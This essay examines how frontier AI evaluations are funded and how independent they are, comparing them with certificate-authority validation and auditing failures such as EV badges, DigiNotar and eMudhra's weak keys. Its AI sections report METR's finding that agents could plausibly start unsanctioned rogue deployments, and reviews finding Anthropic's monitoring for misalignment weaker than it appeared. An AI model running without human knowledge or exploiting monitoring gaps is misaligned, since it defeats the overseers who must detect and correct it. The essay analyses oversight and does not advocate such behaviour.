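For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw written reasoning, and private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down.

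The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considered this a real improvement on earlier arrangements. But until they approved the use of their private information, they could leave the project without anyone outside learning of it. They could also redact any non-public information about themselves, and METR flagged a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. These redaction terms were looser than those proposed in the September letter, which would limit redactions to protecting a few critical interests, such as security and intellectual property.

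METR acknowledged that its work depends on strong relationships with the companies, and that this affected the project's design and smaller decisions along the way. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases it dropped unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

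Leaving out a weakly supported claim is ordinary good practice, and METR stands by its conclusions. But one would expect these kinds of concession from an assessor worried about repeat business, and METR was not charging for its work. For such an evaluator, "renewal" in the payment model means being given access again. A donor can promise to keep funding METR after a harsh report but cannot make OpenAI or Google take part next time.

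### The case for letting developers pay

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, argues in a report that third-party assessments can confirm a company's safety claims, add independent methods and supply expertise the company lacks. If developers get these benefits, it seems odd for charities to pay for the assessments. Fairness is another reason for developers to pay, because they create the risk and earn the revenue. Donors who pay for developers' safety checks are in effect subsidising some of the best-funded companies in the world.

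Developers can also pay more for evaluation than donors have so far. Barnes explained that fundraising limits METR's hiring, especially because METR needs people who might otherwise work at frontier developers, given what those companies pay. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff to check a company like Anthropic. Having six people on site only partly answers this serious complaint. The complaint is also an argument for fees, since the most obvious way to hire more people quickly is to charge the companies that want to be evaluated.

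Direct payment is also faster to arrange. Anthropic named Accenture in the same month that Amodei promised embedded evaluators. A new common fund would first need rules, a board and agreement among rival companies, and a public body would need a budget. Models may change several times in the meantime. Anthropic defends its direct payments to Accenture on roughly these grounds, as a stopgap until pooled or government money exists.

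There is weaker evidence that a paying client takes the work more seriously and gives evaluators more access, as supporters of fees might also argue. METR obtained employee-like access at Anthropic without charging for it, while Apollo charged fees but still faced restrictions on publishing what OpenAI's employees tell it. How much a developer lets evaluators see probably depends more on public pressure and the developer's own attitude than on whether it pays them.

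Fairness is a reason to have developers pay for evaluation, but not to let each developer pick its own evaluator, which caused much of the harm in the payment model. Speed is a better reason for doing both, but it weakens once there has been time to build an alternative.

### Does donors' money compromise evaluators too?

Funding evaluators without developers' money has also drawn criticism. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps the links that the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum have to AI companies and to charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. According to Bak-Coleman, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities support organisations that call themselves independent evaluators, and staff move among the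 companies, charities and evaluators.

Bak-Coleman gives two examples. Page Hedley leads Guidelight, a member of the forum. Hedley was previously a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, which supports METR through one of its pooled funds. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce. Miles Brundage, whom Bak-Coleman does not discuss, made a similar move from policy work at OpenAI to heading AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing.

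Bak-Coleman applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether an outsider who knew the full details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". He asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell, and that a charity called Carboniferous Giving funded the inspectors. He expects evaluators to reply that some donors have moved their AI shares into charitable vehicles, or that some employees have sold theirs. He thinks this reply would miss his point, because he is concerned with the structure and whether the public can see it as legitimate.

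Social ties strengthen the objection. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. He also points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

Evaluators' published policies offer some protection. METR refuses money from AI companies and their current employees, and promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it cannot remove. Barnes's argument about hiring also applies to staff movement. Developers' safety arguments depend on details of how they trained a model, and many of the people who understand those details have worked at a developer. A rule against hiring them would leave evaluators with fewer ties to developers but make them less likely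 to notice a problem.

Bak-Coleman documents connections but doesn't identify a report that an evaluator softened because of a donor or former colleague. It's also unclear which way donors would push. A donor with a fortune in AI shares would gain from reassuring reports. But one who gives out of fear of AI may prefer alarming reports, and an evaluator that kept finding low risk might worry about its next grant. Many AI safety donors give for that reason, and some may also have fortunes in AI shares, so the oil company comparison is less exact than it sounds.

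His point about legitimacy still holds despite these replies. People who read an evaluator's report usually can't check it, so their trust has to rest partly on what they know about the evaluator. The concentration that *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found adds to the problem, because an evaluator with fifteen donors is less secure than it looks if most of them share the same advisers and opinions. The paper recommends a wider range of funders, which seems a better remedy than expecting evaluators to have no history with the industry.

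### METR's criticism of Anthropic

METR has published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are safe enough. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development, and did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. Five months later Anthropic gave METR much deeper access, so the criticism evidently did not end the relationship.

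The October review is a stronger test. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the private version of the report also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

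They had agreed to the work before the October announcement, on older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither. METR made minor changes to wording and method after Anthropic commented, but changed no conclusions.

So an evaluator that charges no fee can publish a damaging judgement even when the developer has a veto. The review doesn't show whether METR's funding was the reason, because no fee-paid evaluator assessed the same material. Apollo or Accenture might have written something just as critical. The Gujarat researchers could compare the same audit firms under two sets of rules, but here there is only one evaluator, one developer and one set of terms. A useful experiment would give the same private report to a donor-funded evaluator and a fee-paid one and publish both reviews.

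The review also put less pressure on Anthropic than the quotations suggest. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with the company's main conclusion, and their findings did not require it to delay a product. A developer that has just promised outside scrutiny may benefit from publishing a critical review like this, because it shows the scrutiny is real. A report that a model was too dangerous to release would be a much harder test of the veto.

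Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that frightening results about what a model can do may serve as advertising for its developer, because a system that could help with cyberattacks must be powerful. Criticism of a company's monitoring has no such benefit, so METR's criticism of Anthropic's monitoring is better evidence of METR's independence than a warning about the abilities of Anthropic's models would be.

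METR used its deeper access to produce its next reports. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

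METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk in that study, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether the redactions mattered, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

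The September letter would probably permit redactions like these, at least for a time, since its signatories accept the protection of intellectual property. But METR reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement about which is right. Before these assessments, Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had welcomed Anthropic's August report on the presumption that it was not "silently omitting the worst of it". METR can now check that presumption from the inside, but Anthropic still has a large say in how much of the evidence everyone else can see, and that would be true whoever paid METR.

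## Why did certificate authorities compete by checking less?

Outside evaluation of frontier AI is too new to show how assessors behave after decades of competing for the same customers. Certificate authorities have competed since the 1990s. They sell three grades of certificate, which differ in how much the authority checks before signing.

### What each grade checks

For domain validation (DV), the simplest grade, the CA confirms only that the applicant controls the domain name. This is the test that shop.example passed. An automated CA sends the applicant a random value, then looks for it on the site or in the domain's address records. Before this kind of automation, a CA might email an address listed for the domain and accept a reply as proof.

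For organisation validation (OV), the CA also checks that the business exists, using public registration documents and sometimes a phone call, a letter or a meeting. For extended validation (EV), the CA does the same work more thoroughly. It ties the domain to one legal entity and records in the certificate where that entity is incorporated. Both grades require the owner to send documents and wait for a person to read them.

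*Security Economics in the HTTPS Value Chain* (Asghari, van Eeten and colleagues) gives list prices for one-year certificates, collected in February 2013. The table combines these prices with typical waiting times.

| Grade | What the CA confirms | Typical wait | Price range | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DV | Control of the domain | Minutes | $0–249 | $81 |
| OV | Control of the domain and the existence of the business | Days | $38–1,172 | $258 |
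| EV | Control of the domain and the legal identity of the business, in more depth | Days or weeks | $100–1,520 | $622 |

The price ranges overlap so much that a customer could pay more for the most basic check at one CA than for the most thorough check at another.

### How the quick check won customers

Until late 2001, web hosting companies typically chose between two CAs, VeriSign and Thawte, according to LinuxSecurity. That October a Boston firm, GeoTrust, launched QuickSSL, a certificate for which it checked only that the buyer controlled the domain. TechWeb's *No-Frills Digital Certificates May Pose Security Risk* reported that a QuickSSL certificate cost $119 and arrived within two hours, while GeoTrust's vetted certificate cost $199 and took two days. John Pescatore, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, warned that the missing identity check "greatly increases the chances of fraud".

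Many customers bought it anyway. Within months GeoTrust claimed 9.31% of the market, though some of that share may have come from the certificate business it had just bought from Equifax. VeriSign acquired GeoTrust in 2006 for $125 million, according to GeoTrust's own history. By December 2010, about half of the certificates on public websites were DV, and most of the rest were OV. Even among the most popular sites that had certificates, only around a tenth used EV.

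### Why buyers had little reason to pay for rigour

A shop owner comparing GeoTrust's two products in 2001 could pay $80 more and wait two days, but visitors would see the same padlock either way. *Let's Encrypt*, by Aas, Barnes and colleagues, adds that browsers technically treat all valid certificates for a domain the same, whatever their grade. An attacker can therefore impersonate a bank that holds an EV certificate without passing an EV check, if any trusted CA wrongly issues the attacker a DV certificate for the bank's domain.

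Security engineers call this a weakest-link problem, because the safety of every site depends on the worst CA. Asghari and colleagues estimated that between 200 and 300 organisations could issue certificates. Suppose there are 200, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of being tricked or hacked into issuing a false certificate for a given bank. The chance that at least one fails in a year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 86.6%. If the bank pays to make its own CA infallible, the chance falls only to 1 − 0.99¹⁹⁹, or 86.5%. The 1% rate is invented and far too high, but the extra spending would buy very little safety at realistic rates too.

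The CA faces a similar problem. When it checks carefully, much of the benefit goes to websites that are other CAs' customers, and its own customers can't see how careful it is. It has more to gain by competing on things they can see, such as speed and price.

### Prices did not race to the bottom

One would expect these conditions to cause a race to the bottom, and several researchers had blamed such a race for the poor security at DigiNotar and other hacked CAs. Asghari and colleagues tested the idea with about 1.5 million valid certificates that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had collected from public websites in 2010.

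They found little sign of competition on price. Three companies, Symantec, GoDaddy and Comodo, had issued more than three quarters of the certificates, and expensive brands often outsold cheap ones. GoDaddy's EV certificates cost about a tenth of what the market leaders charged but had only around 5% of the EV market. RapidSSL, Symantec's budget brand, had less than 0.5% of the DV market. The main exception was GoDaddy's cheap DV certificate, which had 40% of the DV market, perhaps because GoDaddy could sell it along with web hosting.

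Asghari and colleagues attribute the pattern to the services and assurances that came with the certificate. Large companies wanted help managing and billing for thousands of certificates. Their security managers wanted a well-known supplier so that nobody could blame them if something went wrong. They also expected browser makers to hesitate before dropping a very large CA, which made a sudden loss of service less likely. Some CAs also competed on the size of a warranty for defrauded visitors, though the researchers knew of no CA that had paid out.

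The price evidence has some gaps. The researchers matched 2010 market shares with 2013 prices and left out discounts and resellers, one of which charged €12 for a certificate that its maker sold for €49. Sellers sometimes competed on price. GeoTrust announced in 2010 that it was halving its prices to win customers from GoDaddy and others (Dark Reading, *GeoTrust Cuts SSL Certificate Prices By 50%*, 2010). But even after the cut, its QuickSSL Premium certificate started at $149, more than the original QuickSSL had cost nine years earlier.

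The study is good evidence that prices did not collapse, but it did not measure how carefully CAs checked. Buyers were willing to pay extra for the appearance of security, and Asghari and colleagues doubt that this gave CAs much reason to provide actual security. CAs also advertised speed, commonly promising DV certificates in minutes and EV certificates within days or even hours. Some CAs sold useful features, such as a single certificate covering every address under a domain, only with the higher grades, so the large share of OV certificates does not prove that half the market wanted a business check.

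### The green badge

Extended validation (EV) was meant to give websites a reason to pay for stricter checks by making those checks visible to users. Browsers showed the verified company name beside the web address, often in green. The idea was that a bank would pay for the stricter check, and its customers would look for the name and be suspicious of a fake site without it.

In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll showed that the company name on an EV certificate could mislead even when the CA had followed the rules. The payments company Stripe, Inc. is incorporated in Delaware. Carroll incorporated another Stripe, Inc. in Kentucky and bought an EV certificate for it from Comodo. *Extended Validation Is Broken* (Bramus, 2018) quotes his account that incorporation cost $100, the certificate cost $77, and the process took less than an hour of his time. The certificate arrived about 48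 hours after he incorporated. Apple's Safari browser at the time showed the company name in place of the web address, as *12th December 2017* (Willison, 2017) noted, so users could not see the address that would have exposed a fake site.

Comodo revoked the certificate in March 2018. Helme, in *The power to revoke lies with the CA*, called EV the CAs' main source of revenue and argued that Comodo disliked the bad publicity. The company denied trying to silence Carroll. It explained in *On Comodo CA's Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate for Kentucky-based Stripe* (Sectigo, 2018) that an employee had judged the certificate misleading, but conceded that Carroll had made no known attempt to deceive anyone, and apologised. By then another CA had issued a certificate to the Kentucky company. When Hardeman (2018) objected on a Mozilla mailing list, Ryan Sleevi replied that this certificate met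 every stated expectation of the EV guidelines.

A larger problem was that few people noticed the badge. For *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019), researchers at Google hid it from a random 1% of users of Chrome's main release for two weeks and compared them with another 1% who still saw it. Each group had millions of people. People who saw the badge submitted forms on 43.45% of their visits to pages with EV certificates, and those who didn't see it on 43.49%. The two groups were about equally likely to let Chrome fill in their credit card details. The clearest difference was that people who saw the badge opened the panel of information about the site more often, perhaps by clicking on the badge accidentally. Among the 20 most visited EV sites, only one had a statistically significant drop in visits once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

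This experiment used real sites with the badge removed, so it couldn't show whether a missing badge would make people look more closely at a site with a suspicious address, as Thompson and colleagues acknowledge. They also surveyed 1,242 people in the United States and Britain, showing them a PayPal or HSBC login page. Some versions of the badge gave the wrong country for the company, such as Russia or Mexico. The wrong country made no significant difference to how comfortable people felt about logging in, and no more than 8% of any group remarked on it.

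In September 2019, Chrome 77 moved the company name from the address bar to a panel that users had to click to open. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, cited this research and earlier laboratory studies, but accepted that no single study proved the badge useless or impossible to improve. It also gave other reasons, including the space the badge took up. Safari had already dropped the name in 2018, Firefox made a similar change soon after Chrome, and mobile browsers had mostly never shown it, according to Computerworld's *Chrome, Firefox to expunge Extended Validation cert signals*.

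EV could fail even when a CA did the stricter check correctly. In Carroll's case, Comodo correctly established that a company called Stripe, Inc. owned the site. But a visitor wants to know whether this is the Stripe that handles payments, and a company register doesn't show that. Even an accurate name could confuse visitors. Thompson and colleagues give the example of Mint, a personal finance site whose badge named its parent company, Intuit.

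### The case for the smaller check

Defenders of domain validation (DV) can fairly object to calling its spread a fall in standards. A CA lowers its standards when it claims to have verified a business but barely looks at the paperwork. A CA that sells a DV certificate claims only that the applicant controls the domain, which it can test directly. Encryption stops someone on a café's wireless network from reading a customer's password, provided the browser has connected to the right domain. DV is meant to establish that, and checking the company's registration would add no protection against this kind of eavesdropping.

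Stricter checks also leave people unprotected if the added cost or effort puts sites off getting a certificate. Aas and colleagues, who helped to create the free CA Let's Encrypt, report that in 2015 the five largest CAs charged an average of $178 a year for a basic certificate. Installing one could take an administrator over an hour, and about 20% of certificates lapsed before their owners renewed them. At the time, most of the pages that people loaded were unencrypted.

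Automation can also make the check itself more reliable. Let's Encrypt's staff cannot issue a certificate by hand or make an exception for a favoured applicant, which removes a common source of mistakes at other CAs. But even a check of a small claim can fail. An attacker who diverts internet traffic between the CA and a website can intercept the CA's request and supply the right answer, a problem Aas and colleagues describe as unsolved.

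Pescatore's worry about fraud was also reasonable, because a swindler who controls a lookalike domain passes a DV check without lying. Let's Encrypt said before its public launch that someone other than the CA should judge whether a site is legitimate. That division of labour is sensible if someone else does judge the site and visitors know that the CA hasn't.

### What happened when a CA stopped charging

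Let's Encrypt, which issues only DV certificates, opened to the public in December 2015. By January 2019 it had more valid certificates in use than all other CAs combined. According to ISRG (2025), the annual report of the Internet Security Research Group, the non-profit that runs Let's Encrypt, the service grew from 492 million websites to 762 million over the previous year. When the service began, 39% of page loads were encrypted. The figure is now over 95% in many parts of the world, though browser makers and hosting companies also deserve credit.

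The whole organisation spent only about $3 million in 2018 and got 83% of its funding from corporate sponsors that year. By 2025, sponsorships provided 40% of its income, grants 24% and contributions 23%. Sponsors have interests of their own. The board includes employees of Amazon Web Services and OVHcloud, hosting companies that benefit when their customers can get certificates easily. It also includes an employee of Mozilla, which helped found Let's Encrypt and runs one of the root programs that decide whether browsers trust its certificates.

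Paid certificates survived. Aas and colleagues found that the five largest paid CAs charged at least as much in 2019 as in 2015, and GeoTrust recently listed a DV certificate at $192 a year. These list prices do not show a collapse, though they can't show how many customers left. Lindsay (2026) writes in *Who killed the EV cert?* that free certificates crushed the commercial industry, but his company sells identity certificates.

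Let's Encrypt charged no fee but still made mistakes. In 2015 two of its creators realised that one of its checks could let an attacker obtain a certificate for the domain of another website on the same server, and they changed the check. In 2018 an outside researcher, Franz Rosén, found a similar flaw in another method, which Let's Encrypt disabled immediately and later retired. In January 2022 it had to revoke about two million certificates because of a technical error in its validation process. Automation had removed many opportunities for human error, but it also meant that one fault could affect millions of certificates at once.

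None of these incidents involved leniency towards a customer, but an automated DV check leaves little room for leniency whoever pays, because it only tests whether a random value is in the right place. Let's Encrypt also introduced free certificates and full automation together, so their effects can't be separated, much as the effects of random assignment and back-checks couldn't be separated in the Gujarat experiment. Let's Encrypt's record is better evidence that sponsors and donors can pay for a narrow check on a very large scale than that their money makes an assessor stricter.

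Free certificates may have made it easier to correct mistakes. Revoking a certificate inconveniences the site that holds it, so a commercial CA risks losing that site's business. Let's Encrypt had no fees to lose when it revoked two million certificates. Charging for revocation can have the opposite effect. StartCom, an earlier free service, gave away certificates for non-commercial use from 2011 but charged to revoke them, which caused problems in 2014 when a software flaw, Heartbleed, forced many sites to replace theirs.

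### When people misread a narrow check

Most people never learned how little the padlock meant. Lindsay cites Chrome's finding that only 11% of participants in a 2021 study understood the padlock correctly. Nearly all phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, had encrypted connections by 2023, when Chrome replaced the padlock with an icon that looks like a settings button.

A cheap AI evaluation could be misread in the same way. Suppose an evaluator runs an automated set of 500 dangerous requests on a chatbot and accurately reports that it refused 490 of them. The test would be useful, easy to repeat and cheap enough to run on every new version. But if the developer advertises the model as "independently evaluated", a hospital that buys it may assume that someone has also examined how the model behaves on long tasks, how well the company guards it against theft and what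 the company runs internally. This is the abstraction error that Brundage and colleagues warn about, and an evaluator can cause it even when every result it reports is accurate. A developer that benefits from the misunderstanding has little reason to pay for a broader audit. A more impressive label for thorough audits might not help much either, if buyers notice it as little as web users noticed the green badge.

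## Why did the auditors of certificate authorities miss serious failures?

Browser makers require yearly audits of CAs, which the CAs pay for, and these audits have missed some of the web's worst security failures. Most recently, in October 2026, eMudhra, a CA then in good standing, turned out to have made private keys that a laptop could work out in less than a second.

### What the auditor does

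A WebTrust audit starts with a letter in which the CA's managers assert that they follow the rules. The auditor tests that assertion and reports on it, and root programs use the report to help decide whether to trust the CA. Ryan Hurst, a web security specialist, describes this process in Unmitigated Risk's *What Does CPA Canada Have to Do With the WebPKI Anyway?* He adds that browser makers ask for these audits by choice, because they want a report from someone who has seen the CA's operations in person.

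The auditor reads the CA's written policies, talks to staff and examines a sample of records to see whether the CA's controls worked over the period. Sampling catches common faults much better than rare ones. Suppose a CA issues a million certificates in a year and gets 100,000 wrong. An auditor who draws 60 at random has a 99.8% chance of seeing at least one bad certificate. If only 100 are wrong, the chance falls to 0.6%, though one of those 100 might be a false certificate for a bank.

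An auditor's opinion covers less than most people would guess. In February 2024, Digital Age Strategies, a firm in Bengaluru, watched eMudhra generate ten root keys. Its *Independent Assurance Report* (Digital Age Strategies, 2024) says that the firm reviewed the script for the ceremony, tested the controls around the keys and observed staff following the script. The firm concluded that the managers' account of that day was "fairly stated, in all material respects". It made no claim about eMudhra's services beyond the one criterion it had tested. BDO (2018), an earlier auditor of eMudhra, stated in its own report that the WebTrust seal a CA can display adds no further assurance. eMudhra still advertises the recognition, and in its *Q127 Investor Presentation* (2026), published in July, it told investors that it was the only Indian CA with WebTrust recognition in the major browsers.

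Many European CAs use standards from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) instead. Ryan Sleevi, a Google engineer, compared the two schemes in *What's Wrong with the Ecosystem*, a 2018 talk to CAs, auditors and browser makers. He explained that a WebTrust auditor gives an opinion on managers' account of what they did, while an ETSI assessor certifies that an organisation's systems meet the requirements and should keep meeting them. A WebTrust auditor who finds a problem qualifies the opinion. An ETSI assessor can certify a CA that still has faults if the CA agrees by contract to fix them within 90 days. A root program therefore can't assume that a clean WebTrust result and a clean ETSI result mean the same thing.

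The accounting profession disciplines WebTrust auditors. CPA Canada, the Canadian accountants' body, runs the scheme with its American counterpart. The two bodies license audit firms, inspect their work and can punish them, with help from accounting bodies in other countries. In Europe, national accreditation bodies supervise ETSI assessors. A root program has no such authority over an auditor, but it can refuse to accept the auditor's reports.

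### DigiNotar, WoSign and Symantec's partner

DigiNotar, the Dutch CA whose false certificates exposed Gmail users in Iran, held an ETSI certificate from the accounting firm PwC when intruders broke in during the summer of 2011. The security firm Fox-IT later found that DigiNotar kept its most important servers in a physically secure room but left them reachable from another part of its network. A single login with a weak password opened all of them, and the servers Fox-IT examined had no antivirus software. DigiNotar had noticed the intrusion in July and brought in outside security auditors, who missed the false google.com certificate and concluded that DigiNotar had revoked every fraudulent one.

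In 2016 Mozilla found that WoSign, a Chinese CA, had backdated certificates to get around a ban on an outdated signature method. WoSign had also bought another CA, StartCom, without disclosing it, and for a time had issued certificates for whole domains to people who controlled only a subdomain. WoSign's auditor, the Hong Kong office of Ernst & Young, had given Mozilla little warning of these problems in its reports. Mozilla stopped trusting new certificates from WoSign and stopped accepting audits from that office.

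Symantec, then one of the largest CAs, let partner companies check applicants on its behalf. In January 2017 the researcher Andrew Ayer searched the public certificate logs and found unauthorised certificates for domains such as example.com. They came from CrossCert, a Korean partner. Ernst & Young's Korean office had audited CrossCert without exposing the problem. Symantec identified 127 faulty certificates. Google argued that Symantec had supervised its partners so poorly that at least 30,000 certificates were in doubt, which Symantec disputed. Symantec shut down the partner programme, and browser makers later stopped trusting Symantec's own certificates.

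In 2014 the state-run CA of India's National Informatics Centre (NIC) issued unauthorised certificates for Google's domains. Its auditor, CyberQ, had said in 2010 that the requirements it audited against were "equivalent to WebTrust 1.0". The CA Security Council (CASC), a trade group of commercial CAs, could not confirm this from what CyberQ had published. CASC (2014) also pointed out that NIC belonged to the same government department as the body that approved CyberQ.

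### How anyone could find eMudhra's keys

On 30 April 2025, eMudhra generated keys for eight intermediate certificates, six for issuing website certificates and two for issuing software-signing certificates. Anyone who holds the key to a trusted website intermediate can issue a certificate for any site, so these keys should have been among the company's most closely guarded secrets.

The keys used elliptic-curve cryptography. Everyone starts from the same published point, G, on a curve. The owner picks a secret whole number, d, and adds together d copies of G, using a special rule for adding points. The result, dG, is the public key. A computer can get from d to dG quickly even when d is enormous, because it can keep doubling the point instead of adding G one copy at a time. Getting from dG back to d is impractical if d is a random 384-bit number, as it should have been here, because the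 best known methods for ordinary computers need more than 10⁵⁷ steps.

eMudhra's secret numbers each fitted into a single byte, which can hold only the values 0 to 255, and zero is not a valid key. An outsider could calculate G, 2G, 3G and so on, comparing each result with the public key in the certificate, and was certain to find a match within 255 steps. For one of the intermediates the match came at the fourth step, because the private key was 4. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, recovered all eight on a laptop: 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237. Finding them one after another takes 1,019 steps in total.

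Nothing else about the certificates looked wrong. The public key derived from a private key of 4 is a valid point on the curve and passes every format check. Helme said the only way to find out was to try.

eMudhra's co-founder, Kaushik Srinivasan, blamed an error in a script and admitted that the company lacked adequate manual checks, according to Webindia123's *eMudhra appoints KPMG to review digital certificate security incident* (2026). The company said that the script had made the weak keys alongside the strong ones it intended, and that it had found no evidence of misuse, as Free Press Journal reported in *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026). That second statement offers limited comfort, because an attacker would not have had to break into eMudhra, and so would have left no traces there.

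### A missed warning in 2025

The company could have found the problem within weeks. On 29 May 2025 it published revocation lists, which tell software which certificates to stop accepting, for six of the eight intermediates, but the signatures on the lists did not match the keys in the certificates. Sectigo, a larger CA, had cross-signed the intermediates that month, so they were also trusted through its root. It emailed a warning on 3 June, which eMudhra's email filters quarantined. After a second message, eMudhra issued corrected lists on 6 June and blamed a manual process that had selected the wrong keys. It then automated the process and added a check that each signature was valid. The incident report, in Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2025), did not mention weak keys, and the case closed that summer.

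eMudhra must have signed the corrected lists with the weak keys, since those matched the certificates and the lists would not have passed verification otherwise. Its staff may never have seen the keys' values, which are normally hidden by the secure hardware that holds a CA's keys. The new check could not have helped either, because a signature made with the private key 4 is still valid.

### How the browsers responded

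An outsider known as Wayne reported the keys to eMudhra and the browser makers on Saturday 17 October 2026. As proof, Wayne signed a message with each of the eight keys, which only someone who had them could do. Mozilla received the report at 20:06 UTC and had blocked the certificates in Firefox by 22:59, according to Jackson, in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. Chrome blocked them the same day, Apple on the 19th and Microsoft on the 20th, according to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a website set up to publicise the problem. Also on the 20th, Mozilla removed the root above the intermediates from its list, and Google confirmed that Chrome would do the same.

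The keys had been exposed for more than 17 months. The major browsers accept a website certificate only if it appears in public logs, and the logs contained none from these intermediates, so nobody could have used a forged certificate against those browsers' users. But much other software, including curl and Python, usually checks neither the logs nor whether a CA has revoked a certificate, so an attacker could have impersonated the site from which a program downloads its updates. Protecting that software required new versions of Ubuntu, Node.js and many other packages. The blocks and the removal also disrupted legitimate sites. Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2026), the public record of the case, links to complaints that two Indian government sites would no longer load.

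On 22 October eMudhra (2026) announced that it would withdraw from the global website certificate business, citing growing compliance demands and costs. It promised affected customers free replacements through partners. The business brought in only about 1% of eMudhra's revenue, according to EconoTimes' *eMudhra Board Decides to Exit SSL/TLS Certificate Business After Weak Keys* (2026). The threat of losing it may therefore have given eMudhra little reason to take more care. In November, iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reported that eight more eMudhra CAs had been revoked and that Microsoft had withdrawn its trust.

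On 30 October eMudhra named the accounting firm KPMG as the independent external reviewer of its failure. eMudhra chose KPMG and presumably pays it, just as certificate authorities choose and pay their WebTrust auditors.

### Did an auditor see the keys being made?

BDO and Digital Age Strategies issued their two opinions on eMudhra before the weak keys existed, so neither firm approved the keys in those reports. The reports also don't show whether any auditor was present on 30 April 2025. The CAs' common rulebook requires an auditor to report on the creation of a root key after watching it in person or on video. For intermediate keys under a CA's own root, it only recommends that an auditor watch or that the CA make a recording. The stricter rule also covers keys that one company's root certifies for another company, so it arguably applied here because of Sectigo's cross-signing.

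If an auditor did watch, the auditor missed the weak keys. Digital Age Strategies' list of procedures from 2024 shows how that could happen. It covers the script, the controls and the conduct of the staff, but includes no specific test of the strength of the finished keys. If no auditor watched, the next chance to find the problem was the annual audit. The browser makers' rules required a report covering that day by the summer of 2026 at the latest, but the weak keys still did not come to light until Wayne reported them.

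### Money, skill, scope and timing

Hurst thinks auditors are timid because the CAs they audit pay them. An auditor who notices vague wording in a CA's policies can press for more specific wording and risk losing future fees, or let it pass because no rule explicitly forbids it. This is the same incentive as in the payment model, and it is plausible, but Hurst offers no measurements to support it. In Gujarat, researchers repeated the auditors' readings and could show how much the auditors had understated pollution. In these CA cases, there is no evidence to show whether auditors ignored problems or failed to notice them.

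The eMudhra case suggests that money is at most part of the explanation. Browser makers take no fee from eMudhra and had no contract to protect, yet they trusted the weak keys for more than 17 months. Sectigo risked its own reputation by vouching for the keys. Anyone else could have tried the arithmetic, but anyone who did so didn't report it.

Hurst's second explanation is lack of skill. Accountants learn to confirm that a company follows its documented procedures, while security testers look for ways to break things. An accountant could watch a key ceremony follow its script exactly and not realize that the script was faulty. *Key Blocking Mechanism Fails to Validate Historical Public Key Reuse*, a report by naveen.ml, describes a subtler fault that Google found at eMudhra in 2024. The company had introduced a control that September to reject already compromised keys, but the control did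 not check certificates issued before it was switched on. An auditor who asked only whether the control existed would have missed this fault.

A lack of skill doesn't explain everything either, since Sectigo and the browser makers employ people who understand elliptic curves very well. None of these companies routinely compared new CA keys with small multiples of G, though doing so would have taken almost no effort. This suggests that the problem lay in scope, meaning what people were required to check. Sleevi attributes the narrow scope of audits to worries about legal liability. Netscape, which made an early browser, charged CAs $150,000 for inclusion. Microsoft began requiring audits in 2001, largely to limit its own risk. On Sleevi's account, web users were supposed to read each CA's policies and audit report and decide for themselves whether to trust it, so the audits moved responsibility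 onto people who would never read them. He told his audience that anyone who relied on an audit as evidence that a CA was trustworthy was "misusing the system".

Auditors can fairly reply that they check what they are asked to check, and that a careful reader can see the limits in their reports. When the CA Entrust transferred some of its keys to Sectigo in 2025, Deloitte stated in its audit report that it had witnessed the destruction of the remaining copies in Toronto and Ottawa, but had not witnessed the making of the backups or their transfer.

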